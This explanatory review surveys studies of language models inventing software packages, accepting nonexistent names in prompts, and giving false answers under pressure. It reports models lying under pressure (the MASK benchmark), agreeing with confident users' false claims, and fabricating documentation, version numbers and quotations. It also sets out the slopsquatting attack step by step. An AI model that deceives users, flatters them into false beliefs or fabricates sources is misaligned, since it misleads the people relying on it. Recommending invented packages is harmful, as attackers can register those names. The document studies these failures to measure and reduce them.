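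This demand may have raised the rates. In 24 of the 30 tests (16 models in Python and 14 in JavaScript), the published figures show that invented names made up a smaller share of the names in install commands, which the models wrote without being asked, than of all names combined. But models may add install commands mainly for packages they know well, so the comparison doesn't establish that the demand raised the rates.

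Earlier tests by the security researcher Bar Lanyado found much higher rates for the same models, 24.2% for GPT-3.5 and 22.2% for GPT-4, compared with the 5.76% and 4.05% that Spracklen and colleagues found. According to Dark Reading's *Pervasive LLM Hallucinations Expand Code Developer Attack Surface*, Lanyado asked for a package that would solve a problem, then for 10 more that would do the same. Longer lists of references contain a larger share of invented ones, and the same may be true of packages. Nobody has tested whether this explains the gap.

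Models also often invent the same package name again when a request is repeated. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 requests that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Checking whether two answers agree would therefore miss many invented packages, though it may work better for references, which change more from run to run.

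Asking a model whether a name was real worked better for packages than it did for Schwartz's court cases. The researchers gave four models a mixture of real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. Three of the models correctly classified more than 75% of the names they had generated themselves. The fourth, CodeLlama, called most names valid, so a "yes" from it was weak evidence that a package existed.

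### Newer models and live registries

Churilov sent the same requests to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. The first versions of his paper checked package names against old lists. Version 4, from November 2026, replaces those figures with checks against the registries themselves:

1. Software extracts names from install commands and import lines.
2. It removes file paths and other debris, modules that come with the language, and names that the registry wouldn't accept. It also removes the import names of real packages, such as bs4, unless the model told the user to install something under that name.
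3. It looks up each remaining name in two different ways, and repeats both checks at least 12 hours later. The name counts as absent only if all four checks agree.
4. If a package does exist, its creation date decides the matter. A package that is older than the model's response was never an invention, while a newer one means that somebody has since registered an invented name.

These corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The biggest reduction came from import names of real packages, which the earlier versions had counted as wrong even though the code was correct.

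| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Responses with an invented package | Responses without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per response, because it gave no usable code for nearly a third of the requests. Churilov classifies these replies as refusals. Some were probably reasonable, since not every Stack Overflow question needs code.

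The best of the five models matches GPT-4 Turbo's 2024 result, which suggests that the top models have improved little. But the two studies collected names differently, and nobody has applied the 2026 corrections to the 2024 data. The requests have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them, which would make their rates look better than they should.

The open model DeepSeek V3.2 now does about as well as the commercial ones. Small open models still do far worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, including some with fewer than two billion parameters, invented 24.7% of their Python packages on average. Mistakenly counting modules that come with Python as invented would have raised that figure to 32.3%.

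All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 package names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. Just over half differ by one character from the name of a registered package. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same wrong names from shared training text, or that they extend common naming patterns too far. Both explanations are plausible, but he didn't test either.

### Slopsquatting

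An invented package would be a minor nuisance if the installation always failed, but anyone can register the name:

1. An attacker asks a model for code many times and notes the packages it invents.
2. The attacker publishes a malicious package under one of those names.
3. The model gives the same name to another programmer.
4. The programmer installs the package, and the attacker's code runs on their computer.

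Registering a package under a name that a chatbot invented is called slopsquatting. Nesbitt (2025) writes in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* that Seth Larson suggested the term while the two were discussing the attack in April 2025. The attack depends on models inventing the same names repeatedly, and a name that several models invent can reach users of all of them. Because the installation succeeds, the programmer doesn't get the error that a missing package would cause.

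Lanyado showed that people do install such packages. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Automated systems that copy or scan the registry also download packages, so presumably far fewer than 30,000 people followed a chatbot's advice.

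Churilov found that of 2,282 package names that didn't exist when the models produced them, somebody had registered 25 (1.1%) about six months later. At least one of these packages contained malware, which npm removed. Another was an empty placeholder that its publisher described as a reservation. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others. Security researchers also register names to keep attackers from using them, so 1.1% is not the rate of attacks.

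The study also includes an accidental experiment, because a list of the names that all five models invent was public by mistake from 30 April 2026 until November. Somebody registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% in both groups. With so few registrations, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as an increase from 1% to about 10.5%, so it doesn't show that publishing such a list is safe.

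In Churilov's data, models also recommended at least 23 package names that had belonged to malicious packages the registries had already removed.

In April 2025, Spracklen said there were no confirmed attacks of this kind outside research, according to IT Brew's *why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025). The malware Churilov found doesn't clearly change that. It shows that someone registered a malicious package under an invented name, but not that they got the name from a model or that a model led anyone to install the package.

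### Whether a more specific coding request helps

*Importing Phantoms* (Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) reports no test of prompt specificity, although its abstract lists the "specificity of the coding task request" among the things that affect how often models invent packages. It gives average rates by language (14.73% for JavaScript, 23.14% for Python and 24.74% for Rust) and finds that larger models invent fewer packages, while models specialised in coding invent more.

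Krishna and colleagues combined seven openings, such as "Give examples of five Python libraries which", with 13 tasks. The tasks range from working with Flask, a popular web package, to drawing a schematic on a Tektronix computer from the 1970s, and one involves a database that appears to be fictional. Comparing invention rates across the openings and tasks would have shown whether asking for five libraries or asking about obscure subjects causes more inventions. The paper doesn't make that comparison, so it isn't evidence that a more specific request helps or hurts.

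The two larger studies allow an indirect comparison. Across the five newer models, Churilov found these shares of invented packages:

| Source of the requests | Popular before 2023 | Popular in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 2.28% | 3.10% |
| Written by a language model | 4.79% | 5.44% |

All five models invented more in response to requests written by a language model. Churilov suggests this is because synthetic requests differ from the models' training text and so expose weaknesses that real questions don't, but he didn't test this.

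Another possibility is that the wording of these requests encourages fabrication. One asks for code that "imports the necessary libraries" and uses an algorithm called Fuzzy Self-Tuning PSO. It combines a narrow topic with a demand for packages, whereas a programmer's question may need no package. If the wording does matter, added detail makes fabrication more likely in this case. This explanation is also untested, and the two sets of requests differ in many other ways.

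Identical requests gave the opposite result in 2024, which is a problem for both explanations. In 29 of the 30 tests by Spracklen and colleagues, models invented more packages for the Stack Overflow questions than for the synthetic requests. For CodeLlama 7B in Python, the rates were 32.5% and 21.5%. The difference may come from how the researchers collected the names. A model that has to name a package for a question that needs none may well invent one. Churilov took names only from the code, so such a question would usually add nothing to his count. The models also differ, and neither study separates these causes.

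A proper test would keep the programming task the same and vary only the detail in the request, as Sadi and colleagues did for factual questions, but none of these studies did that for packages. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) concludes that prompt quality affects hallucinations in code, but many of the hallucinations it counts are code that doesn't do what the user asked. A clearer request could easily reduce those without making the model any less likely to invent packages.

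### Rare, private and changed functions

The subject of the request has a clearer effect than its wording. Spracklen and colleagues found that all 16 models they tested in Python invented more packages for recent topics, by about 10% on average. They attribute this partly to the cutoff in the models' training data.

This can't be the whole explanation, because all five newer models, released long after 2023, also did worse on topics from that year than on older ones. People may have written less about packages that became popular later, which would fit the results for references.

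Models can get rarely used functions wrong even in well-known services. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024) tested whether models could complete calls to cloud computing services. For rarely used functions, 68% of the calls by IBM's Granite-Code-20B were invalid, and more than half of those were to functions that don't exist. This means the model invented a function in at least a third of its attempts. The prompt required a single call and nothing else, so "I don't know" was not an allowed answer.

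Private code is even harder for models. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) tested four small models on 200 pieces of code from a Huawei project. On average, the models invented 12.75% of calls to public packages, but 85.25% of calls to functions that existed only within the project, which they had presumably never seen.

A programmer is better off than someone who wants references or court cases, because they can usually look up their own project's functions and paste the definitions into the prompt. The model then doesn't have to guess the names. A more precise request for a call to the company's billing function would still leave the model guessing if the prompt didn't show how that function is defined.

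There is less evidence about functions that have changed. *Beyond Functional Correctness* has a category for code that confuses different versions of a library, or similar libraries, but the large studies count only package names. Such errors also aren't always fabrications. The data package pandas removed the function DataFrame.append in 2023, after programmers had used it for years in tutorials and published code. A model that still uses it is giving outdated information, though the error message looks the same as for a function that never existed. Stating the installed version in the prompt can help only if the model has learned what changed in that version.

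## Requests that name something that does not exist

The name of something that doesn't exist can also come from the user, who may have misremembered a package's name or copied it from another chatbot's answer. If a user asks for a summary of the Halvorsen trial of school start times and nobody ever ran it, the only good reply is to say so, or at least that the chatbot has no information about it.

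When a request names something that does not exist, the model continues a text that already contains the name, and texts that begin this way usually go on to describe the thing they name. Most people who ask how to use a package have a real one in mind, so the training text presumably contains few replies saying "there is no such package". Dahl and colleagues saw a similar tendency in law, where models often accepted false assumptions in questions.

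### Copying a false number from the prompt

The clearest evidence of what happens inside a model comes from models that describe pictures, because researchers can compare the prompt with the picture. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on three such models, each with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

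The researchers first asked each model how many objects a picture contained, and kept only the pictures that it counted correctly. They then asked it to describe more objects than there were, such as "the four waterlilies" in a picture of three. When a picture contained two to four objects, the models usually gave the true number, but they accepted the false number in roughly 20–40% of cases, mostly when it was off by one. With more than four objects, they accepted it up to 80–90% of the time, and one reply described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

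The models had given correct counts for these same pictures, so the false number overrode information they had. They tended to follow the prompt more when they were less sure of the count. This correlation was moderate in two models (0.37 and 0.46) and weak in the third (0.10).

The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible. These components carry information from earlier tokens to the point where the model is writing, and a model has hundreds of them. The researchers disabled the heads one at a time by replacing each head's output with its average, and noted how often the reply switched from the prompt's number to the true one. They then disabled the most influential heads together, three in one model and ten in each of the others.

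| Model | Gave the prompt's number, before | After | Gave the true number, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43% | 1% | 46% | 78% |
| Qwen2-VL | 57% | 3% | 38% | 71% |
| Janus-Pro | 64% | 10% | 31% | 71% |

Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers had little effect, and the models could still count about as well as before. Disabling the influential heads also made the models less likely to repeat a false colour from the prompt, such as purple for a banana, so these heads seem to copy more than numbers.

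Two of the three models share a language model but process images differently, and five of their ten most influential heads are the same. This suggests that the copying happens mainly in the part that handles text, which makes the result relevant to chatbots in general. Counting waterlilies is still very different from inventing a software package, because a picture gives the model information that can correct the prompt. When a prompt names a package that doesn't exist, the model can only detect that the name is unfamiliar. Larger models may also work differently.

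### Asking whether something exists

The same false name causes fewer problems when the user asks whether it is real. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, made up 62,411 names for things that don't exist by recombining parts of real names. Nearly half are medical terms, such as "hemophilia lymphoma", and the rest include scientific and legal terms, conferences and disasters. They kept only names that never appeared in more than 2.3 trillion tokens of text, and counted any reply that didn't abstain as a hallucination.

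Six small open models hallucinated on 16.2% of questions about whether a thing existed and 33.4% of questions about what it meant. The table shows the rates for invented terms in four of the models that Jung and Gonen tested:

| Model | "Does it exist?" | "What does it mean?" | "When did it originate?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 2.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning setting | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% |
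| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% |

Jung and Gonen conclude that models are more likely to fabricate when the prompt presupposes that the thing exists. The results for gpt-oss and Gemma 3 fit this well. But asking when a term originated also presupposes that it exists, and Gemini and Llama did at least as well on that question as on whether the term exists.

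Some of the invented terms also have an obvious meaning, such as "levamisole dermatitis", since levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin. A model that explains the term as skin inflammation caused by levamisole has interpreted it sensibly, but the reply counts as a hallucination unless the model presents it as a guess. The high rates for questions about meaning therefore probably include some harmless answers. If a model gave a date of origin for the term, however, it would be making the date up.

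Asking a chatbot whether something exists before asking about it takes little effort, but it isn't a dependable check. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 29% of invented events, places and other named entities as real. Some of the small models that rejected the most invented names also declined more questions about real ones, so a "no" can be wrong too. Even a correct refusal can mislead, since 11 of the 64 abstaining replies that Jung and Gonen read contained false claims about something related.

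### Impossible programming requests

Invented names have the most obvious consequences in programming, where someone may install whatever the model recommends. Dasu and colleagues gave 17 open-weight models 270 requests that nobody could fulfil. They wrote the requests by hand and attached a note to each one explaining what was wrong with it. The requests fall into three groups:

- Theoretical impossibilities, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory.
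- Plausible names of things that don't exist, such as the Rust package serde_ultra.
- A mixed group that includes misspelled names of real packages, libraries from the wrong programming language, and textbook problems with a twist.

Another 91 requests were controls. The researchers made each one by changing an impossible request just enough to make it possible, for example by replacing the invented package with a real one that does the same job. Without these controls, a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

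Claude Opus 4.6 classified the 6,137 replies using the notes, and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. The models fabricated an answer to 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. They gave a sound answer to the remaining 15% without refusing, for instance by correcting a misspelled name. The fabrication rate ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B.

On the controls, where a real solution existed, the models wrongly refused once in 1,547 replies and fabricated something in about 5% of them.

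The type of false name made a large difference:

| What the request named | Replies with a fabrication |
|---|---|
| An invented npm package | 94% |
| An invented Rust package | 87% |
| An invented C header file | 76% |
| An invented Python module | 63% |
| An invented Go module | 63% |
| An invented Java function or class | 33% |
| A misspelled real package | 14% |

A misspelled name is close to one the model has learned well, so the model is likely to produce the correct spelling, but an invented name has no correct version. The npm figure comes from only 12 requests, but ten of them fooled at least 16 of the 17 models.

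This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku declined by default to answer a question about Michael Batkin, an unknown person. Package names such as express-fastrouter may not trigger that kind of refusal because they consist of familiar parts (Express is a popular tool for building web servers). Nobody has tested this explanation.

### Why larger models still accept invented names

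Larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibilities, but improved far less on invented names:

| Size of model | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible invented names | Invented npm and Rust packages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters (4 models) | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14–32 billion (8 models) | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more (5 models) | 32% | 61% | 85% |

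A larger model can learn the famous impossibility results from the many textbooks and lecture notes that repeat them, but no text lists the packages that nobody has written. To reject an invented package, a model has to detect that the name is unfamiliar, and npm also contains a huge number of real packages that rarely appear in its training data. Jung and Gonen found that models treat invented names and rare real names alike. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and subject, abstention rates for invented names correlated at 0.755 with those for rare real names, but only at 0.322 with those for common ones.

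The groups differ in more than size. The four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024 and the five largest from 2025 and 2026, so newer training methods may explain some of the improvement. Dasu and colleagues also ran the models of up to 32 billion parameters in a compressed form. Their best comparison is between two models from one family, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which both fabricated answers to 46% of all the impossible requests. The larger one did slightly better on theory (26% against 30%) and no better on invented names (80% against 79%).

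MiniMax-M3 was an exception, with a rate of 31% on plausible invented names. It reasons at length before it answers, and on 28 of the 361 requests it used its entire output limit without answering. Eight of those 28 were controls that it could have solved. With a limit eight times higher, it finished 23 of the 28.

### Documentation for a package that nobody wrote

One published reply shows why a reader might not suspect anything. The user needed to use the npm package dotenv-vault-lite to load environment variables, which are settings that a program reads from its surroundings. The package doesn't exist. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, nevertheless wrote what looks like a page of documentation:

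1. It gave the installation command, `npm install dotenv-vault-lite`.
2. It showed the line that loads the package and reads the settings file.
3. Under a heading about advanced usage, it set three options: the file's location, its text encoding and a debug mode.
4. It added a version for the language TypeScript and a warning not to store the settings file with the program's code.

All three options exist in dotenv, a real and widely used package, and the warning is sound advice for its users. The model seems to have attached dotenv's documentation to the invented name. A programmer who knows dotenv would recognise almost everything in the reply, which makes the false name easier to accept. Sixteen of the 17 models fabricated an answer to this request.

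Other replies contained details that a reader would expect someone to have looked up. Such details are evidence only if someone has checked them. DeepSeek-V3.2 listed the invented Rust package regex_jit as version 0.1.0, which is easy to guess because Rust's own tools give new packages that number by default. MiniMax-M3 attributed an invented npm package to Microsoft. In reply to one of the theoretical requests, gpt-oss-120b made up a quotation from an Intel manual.

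About two thirds of the fabrications came without a caveat. Another 19% came with a warning that something might not exist or might be impossible, but the model still wrote the code. These shares are approximate, because the judge's labels matched the human labels on the type of fabrication only 67% of the time.

Most fabrications involving invented names would fail during installation or when the program tried to load the package. But in 18% of them, the model wrote ordinary code with real packages and claimed that it used the invented one. That code may run, and looking up its packages in a registry would not expose the false claim.

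### Requests that sound routine

Dasu and colleagues also varied how the requests sounded by putting each one into one of ten standard frames:

| Frame | Requests | Replies with a fabrication | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example for internal documentation | 23 | 64% | 52–76% |
| Modernising a service | 26 | 63% | 51–75% |
| "Here's a task" | 31 | 61% | 51–70% |
| Bare command | 30 | 58% | 48–68% |
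| Request from a tech lead | 29 | 56% | 47–65% |
| Deadline | 24 | 52% | 42–62% |
| Programming together | 24 | 50% | 38–62% |
| "How can I…?" with a minimal example | 21 | 49% | 38–60% |
| "Quick question" | 30 | 44% | 33–54% |
| Someone learning the language | 32 | 43% | 32–53% |

The rates were highest when the task sounded like routine, already approved work, and lowest when it sounded like a question. The rate for the internal documentation frame was 21 percentage points higher than for the two lowest frames, with an interval of 8 to 34. Mentioning a deadline or a tech lead didn't raise the rate above that of a bare command.

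Each request appeared in only one frame, though, so the frames differ in their requests as well as their wording. The frames ranked in the same order when the researchers adjusted for the type of request, but requests of the same type can still vary in difficulty. The choice of request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes overall, compared with 15% for the model. With only 21 to 32 requests per frame, a few unusually convincing names could move a frame several places up or down the table. Putting every request into all ten frames would remove this problem.

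The result is still plausible, and it suggests an easy change of wording. "Is there an npm package called dotenv-vault-lite, and what does it do?" leaves room for a "no", unlike "Write an example for our internal docs". None of the ten frames included a question about whether the package existed, so the closest evidence for this wording is Jung and Gonen's comparison.

### Baits and false alarms

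Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, report that problems became more common as requests became more deceptive. They gave 300 Python requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that people can run on their own computers, and used software to flag any package in its code that was missing from PyPI or had suspicious-looking details there. The model then tried once more. Both attempts failed for 0–10% of routine requests and 40–73% of the most deceptive ones.

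These rates include more than invented packages, because 90 of the 179 flags concerned names that were registered on PyPI. The most common of these names was pil, with 36 flags, followed by faiss with 10. Programmers do import the image package Pillow as PIL and the search package faiss-cpu as faiss, so many of the flagged lines may have been correct. At least 54 of the 90 flags for registered names concern the normal import name of a real package. Some of the deceptive requests also contained no false name. They asked for something like the newest and most capable library for a task, so any invented name came from the model.

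Ten of the requests directly named invented packages. The model used only one of these names, ultrarag, exactly as given. In three cases it used a similar name, such as fastyaml when the user had asked for fastyamlparser, and in the other six it suggested real packages instead. The small models in the study by Dasu and colleagues did far worse.

Ten requests are too few to explain the difference. Names like smartocrpro may sound less convincing than serde_ultra, and in the larger study the models also treated made-up Python names as real less often than made-up npm names. Raj and Sahu elsewhere list pdfgenius, one of the ten names, among those that kept appearing in the model's output, so the model didn't always reject even these names.

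### Invented details in medical cases

The nonexistent thing can be a detail in the request rather than its subject. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested this with descriptions of patients in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable to adversarial hallucination attacks*. According to a summary by the company Respan, they wrote 300 cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a laboratory test, a physical sign or a condition. They gave the cases to six models and counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail.

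The models elaborated on the invented detail in 66% of cases on average. When Omar and colleagues added a cautionary instruction to the prompt, the average fell to 44%. GPT-4o had the best results, and its rate fell from 53% to 23%. Changing the temperature made no significant difference. The models were slightly more likely to elaborate on the invented detail in short cases than in long ones.

A follow-up paper, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-5. Respan reports that, without a cautionary prompt, GPT-5's rate of accepting invented details was 65%, worse than GPT-4o's 53%. With a cautionary prompt, the rate fell to 7.67%, according to another company's summary, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*. If these figures are right, GPT-5 could tell that something was wrong with most of the invented details, but usually didn't act on it unless the prompt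 told it to be careful.

A less favourable explanation is that the model becomes suspicious of every unfamiliar test, which would produce the same low score because every case contained an invented detail. Finding out whether the caution improves the model's judgement would also require cases whose details are all real but sometimes obscure. Dasu and colleagues used controls for this reason.

Models can do much better when the question is about the name and lets them answer that they don't know it. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers asked 57 models to classify 200 invented species of microbe and allowed the answer "NA" for unknown species. The models classified the invented species in 33.6% of replies, with individual rates ranging from 0.5% to 92%. GPT-5 correctly rejected 97.5% of the names. The gap between this result and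 its 65% rate on the patient cases can't be attributed to the "NA" option alone, because the invented detail in a patient's notes is one of many and the user hasn't asked about it.

Medical training does not always make a model less likely to hallucinate about invented conditions. Jung and Gonen used invented medical terms to compare two medical models with general models from the same families. MedGemma 4B hallucinated on 47% of the questions, compared with 90% for the general Gemma 3 4B. However, BioMistral 7B hallucinated on 76%, compared with 67% for the general Mistral model.

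The harm a fabrication does also depends on what the model adds. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, point out that an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol would lead a clinician to do different things, although a hallucination rate counts them equally. Likewise, in the patient cases, a model that repeats a false laboratory result in its summary does less harm than one that recommends treatment because of it.

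### How often real prompts contain a false name

Researchers designed these prompts to fool models, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary users get fabricated answers. Dasu and colleagues caution that their rates apply only to their benchmark. Eleven of their 270 requests fooled all 17 models and ten fooled none, so a different selection could have given a much higher or lower average.

DeepSeek V3.2 was tested in two of the package studies, which allows a rough comparison with ordinary requests. It invented a package in 2.66% of its replies to Churilov's requests, which weren't designed to trick it. In the study by Dasu and colleagues, it accepted all 22 invented npm and Rust packages. Even if it accepted every false name that users gave it, about one request in 38 would have to contain a false name to cause as many fabrications as the model produces without one. That seems high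 for everyday programming, but nobody has measured how often users name packages that don't exist.

False names may be more common in long conversations, because the chatbot can introduce them. In *Mata*, ChatGPT supplied the false case name that Schwartz then used when he asked for the text of the decision. The same happens when a programmer asks how to configure a package that the chatbot has just invented, or pastes its name into another chatbot for a second opinion. A test that starts with a planted false name closely resembles the later part of such a conversation, even if few people would begin one that way.

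## Deadlines, insistence and demands for a short or definite answer

A prompt can also press a model for an answer without telling it anything more about the subject. This pressure takes at least four forms:

| Pressure | Example | What it pushes the model to do |
|---|---|---|
| Social | "My professor says later school starts cut sleep." | Agree with the user |
| Repeated | "I know you have the figure. Try again." | Give up a refusal, or defend or change an earlier answer |
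| Emotional or commanding tone | "You will answer immediately." | Comply, or comfort the user, instead of pointing out a problem |
| Format | "Answer in three words", or a form with a required field | Leave out doubts, or fill a gap |

### Agreeing, lying and guessing

Models under pressure can give wrong answers for different reasons. If a user insists that later school starts shorten teenagers' sleep and the model goes along with it, researchers call this sycophancy. If a school's chatbot is instructed to promote the new timetable and tells parents that pupils gain two hours of sleep, but says 34 minutes when someone asks neutrally, some researchers would call this lying. If the model has no figure for the school but gives one because the user demands a number, it is guessing. Sycophancy can overlap with lying or guessing, since a model that agrees with the user may or may not have had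 the right answer.

A neutral question may help users get an answer, but only if the model has it.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, developed a way to separate lying from ignorance. They treat a model's "belief" as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it towards a different one:

1. The researchers write a prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false about a checkable fact, for instance in a press statement.
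2. They ask the model about the same fact three times in neutral wording. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions as a consistency check.
3. Another language model reads each reply and extracts its position on the fact.
4. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie. Evasive replies don't count, and neither do cases where the model has no consistent belief.

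A model that gives the same wrong answer with and without pressure is therefore inaccurate but not lying. The researchers tested 30 models on 1,500 examples. Four of them show the range:

| Model | Lied | Stated its belief | Right when asked neutrally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 23.0% |

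In the remaining cases, the model evaded the question or had no consistent belief. That explains much of the low rate for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that got few of the facts right. Across model families, models trained with more computing power were more accurate but lied more often. The link between computing power and lying weakened but didn't disappear when the researchers excluded cases without a consistent belief.

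These rates don't show how often chatbots deceive the person they are talking to. Some of the prompts ask for text that would mislead somebody else, so the user may have wanted the falsehood. The researchers wrote situations in which a false statement would plausibly mislead someone, but they didn't measure whether a model intended to deceive. Even so, the results show that a model can give false information under pressure about something it gets right in neutral conditions.

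### Confident users

The best of these experiments on social pressure concerns users who sound sure of a false claim. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models 580 prompts in English, French and Spanish that contained conspiracy theories, urban legends, fictional diseases and similar falsehoods. The user sounded unsure in 227 prompts ("Could it be true that…") and confident or very confident in the other 353 ("I firmly believe that…"). Three language models decided by majority vote whether each reply rejected the claim or at least expressed uncertainty.

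Ten of the 17 models rejected significantly fewer false claims when the user sounded confident, with accuracy falling by up to 15%. The difference was not significant for the other seven, including all three Claude models. In some of the confident prompts, the user is simply sure of the claim. In others, the user attributes it to a clever teacher or to friends at prestigious universities, or says that many people agree with it. The comparison groups all these prompts together, so it can't show whether an appeal to authority has more effect than plain confidence.

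A model that endorses an urban legend is repeating somebody else's invention rather than making up a new one, so the experiment is better evidence about agreement than about fabrication. Mentioning a deadline or a tech lead also made no clear difference in the impossible coding requests.

### Errors after harmless changes of prompt

A model can also get a known fact wrong when the prompt changes in a way that applies no pressure. Simhi and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model every question six times and kept the questions it answered correctly every time. They then asked those questions again with new text before them.

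In one version, the new text told the model to be accurate and truthful. Another told a story about two students, Alice and Bob, who have to answer a hard test. Bob is the weaker student, he only needs to pass, and guessing is better than leaving a question blank. This puts into the prompt the same incentive that Kalai and colleagues blame for guessing. The table shows how often the models got a question wrong that they had previously answered correctly six times:

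| Model | TriviaQA, told to be truthful | TriviaQA, Alice and Bob | Natural Questions, told to be truthful | Natural Questions, Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.0% | 4.2% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.3% | 6.2% | 11.9% | 13.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.9% | 6.4% | 9.7% | 12.3% |

When instructed to be truthful, Llama changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The story about Alice and Bob led to more errors than the truthful instruction in every case, but always by less than 3 percentage points. The story also contained deliberate spelling mistakes, so the encouragement to guess may not explain even that small difference.

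Some of these errors may have nothing to do with the added text. The original prompts included three example questions with answers, while the new ones included only one. The researchers also kept only questions that a model had got right six times out of six, and some of those successes were probably lucky. A better baseline would use a prompt with one example and no added text. Without that baseline, the experiment shows that knowledge in small models is fragile, but not how many errors a particular wording causes.

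In other experiments on pressure, if a model does worse after a user adds an angry sentence, the anger may not be the cause. A neutral sentence of the same length might have had a similar effect.

### Challenging or repeating a question

*The MASK Benchmark* includes a category called "Doubling Down", in which the user asks the model to confirm something false it has already said, while it is still playing the same role. Lies were not concentrated in any of the benchmark's six categories. Asking for confirmation therefore doesn't reliably lead a model to correct itself, but these prompts also don't seem notably worse than the others.

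Removing the pressure worked better. The researchers followed up GPT-4o's replies by, for example, taking the model out of its assigned role and asking whether its reply had been true. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels of honest or lying in 83.6% of cases, so the model could often identify its own false statements once the pressure to maintain them was gone.

This kind of admission depends on the model having the right answer, and ChatGPT presumably didn't have one for the invented cases in *Mata*. Users usually can't tell whether the model has the right answer.

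Repeating the same request in a fresh session isn't a good way to check an answer. When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times, GPT-4o lied at least once on 63.0% of the examples, compared with 44.5% in a single run. If every example had carried a 44.5% risk in each run, 99.7% of them would have produced at least one lie in ten runs. The lies were therefore concentrated on certain prompts, and a user who resends one of those prompts will often get another lie.

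These were separate runs, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a user argues with a model for several turns. *Phare* also used single messages to test confident users, so its results show how a model first responds to a false claim, but not whether it accepts the claim if the user repeats it after being corrected.

### Commands and emotional language

A stronger command doesn't always produce more fabrication. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Tone Matters*, tested this with three small models that interpret pictures, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They generated 600 pictures in which the requested detail was missing or illegible, such as the name on a badge. The models received five versions of each request:

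1. Is the name clearly visible? Answer yes or no.
2. Please attempt to transcribe the name.
3. Accurately transcribe the name.
4. You are required to provide the transcription.
5. You will immediately provide the name "without refusal, explanation, or deviation".

Human raters judged whether each reply contained an invented detail. All three models fabricated details much more often in response to the second version than the first. But the first version doesn't ask for a name, and a model can answer it correctly with "No", so much of the increase may come from the change of task rather than the tone.

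After that, the rates didn't rise steadily. Fabrication fell in Qwen3-VL between the second and third versions, in Qwen2-VL between the third and fourth, and in MiniCPM-V between the fourth and fifth. Hong and colleagues suggest that hostile language triggers safety training, which makes the models refuse. That might explain the result for MiniCPM-V, but the other two drops came before the harshest version. Even that version is a blunt order without insults or threats, so the experiment doesn't test how models respond to threats.

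The published examples raise two more problems. For pictures of clocks, the fifth version of the request asks for the name on the clock, while the earlier versions ask for the time. In reply to the fifth version of the badge request, a model declined to give the name because doing so might compromise privacy. The study counts a refusal as a good answer, but this one implies that the model could read an illegible name, so a lower fabrication rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model recognised what was missing.

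In one of the clock examples, the prompt's tone seems to have affected the model's confidence more than its answer. When asked to "attempt" a reading, the model wrote that the watch "seems to read approximately 3:13". It stated the same time as a fact in reply to the strongest command.

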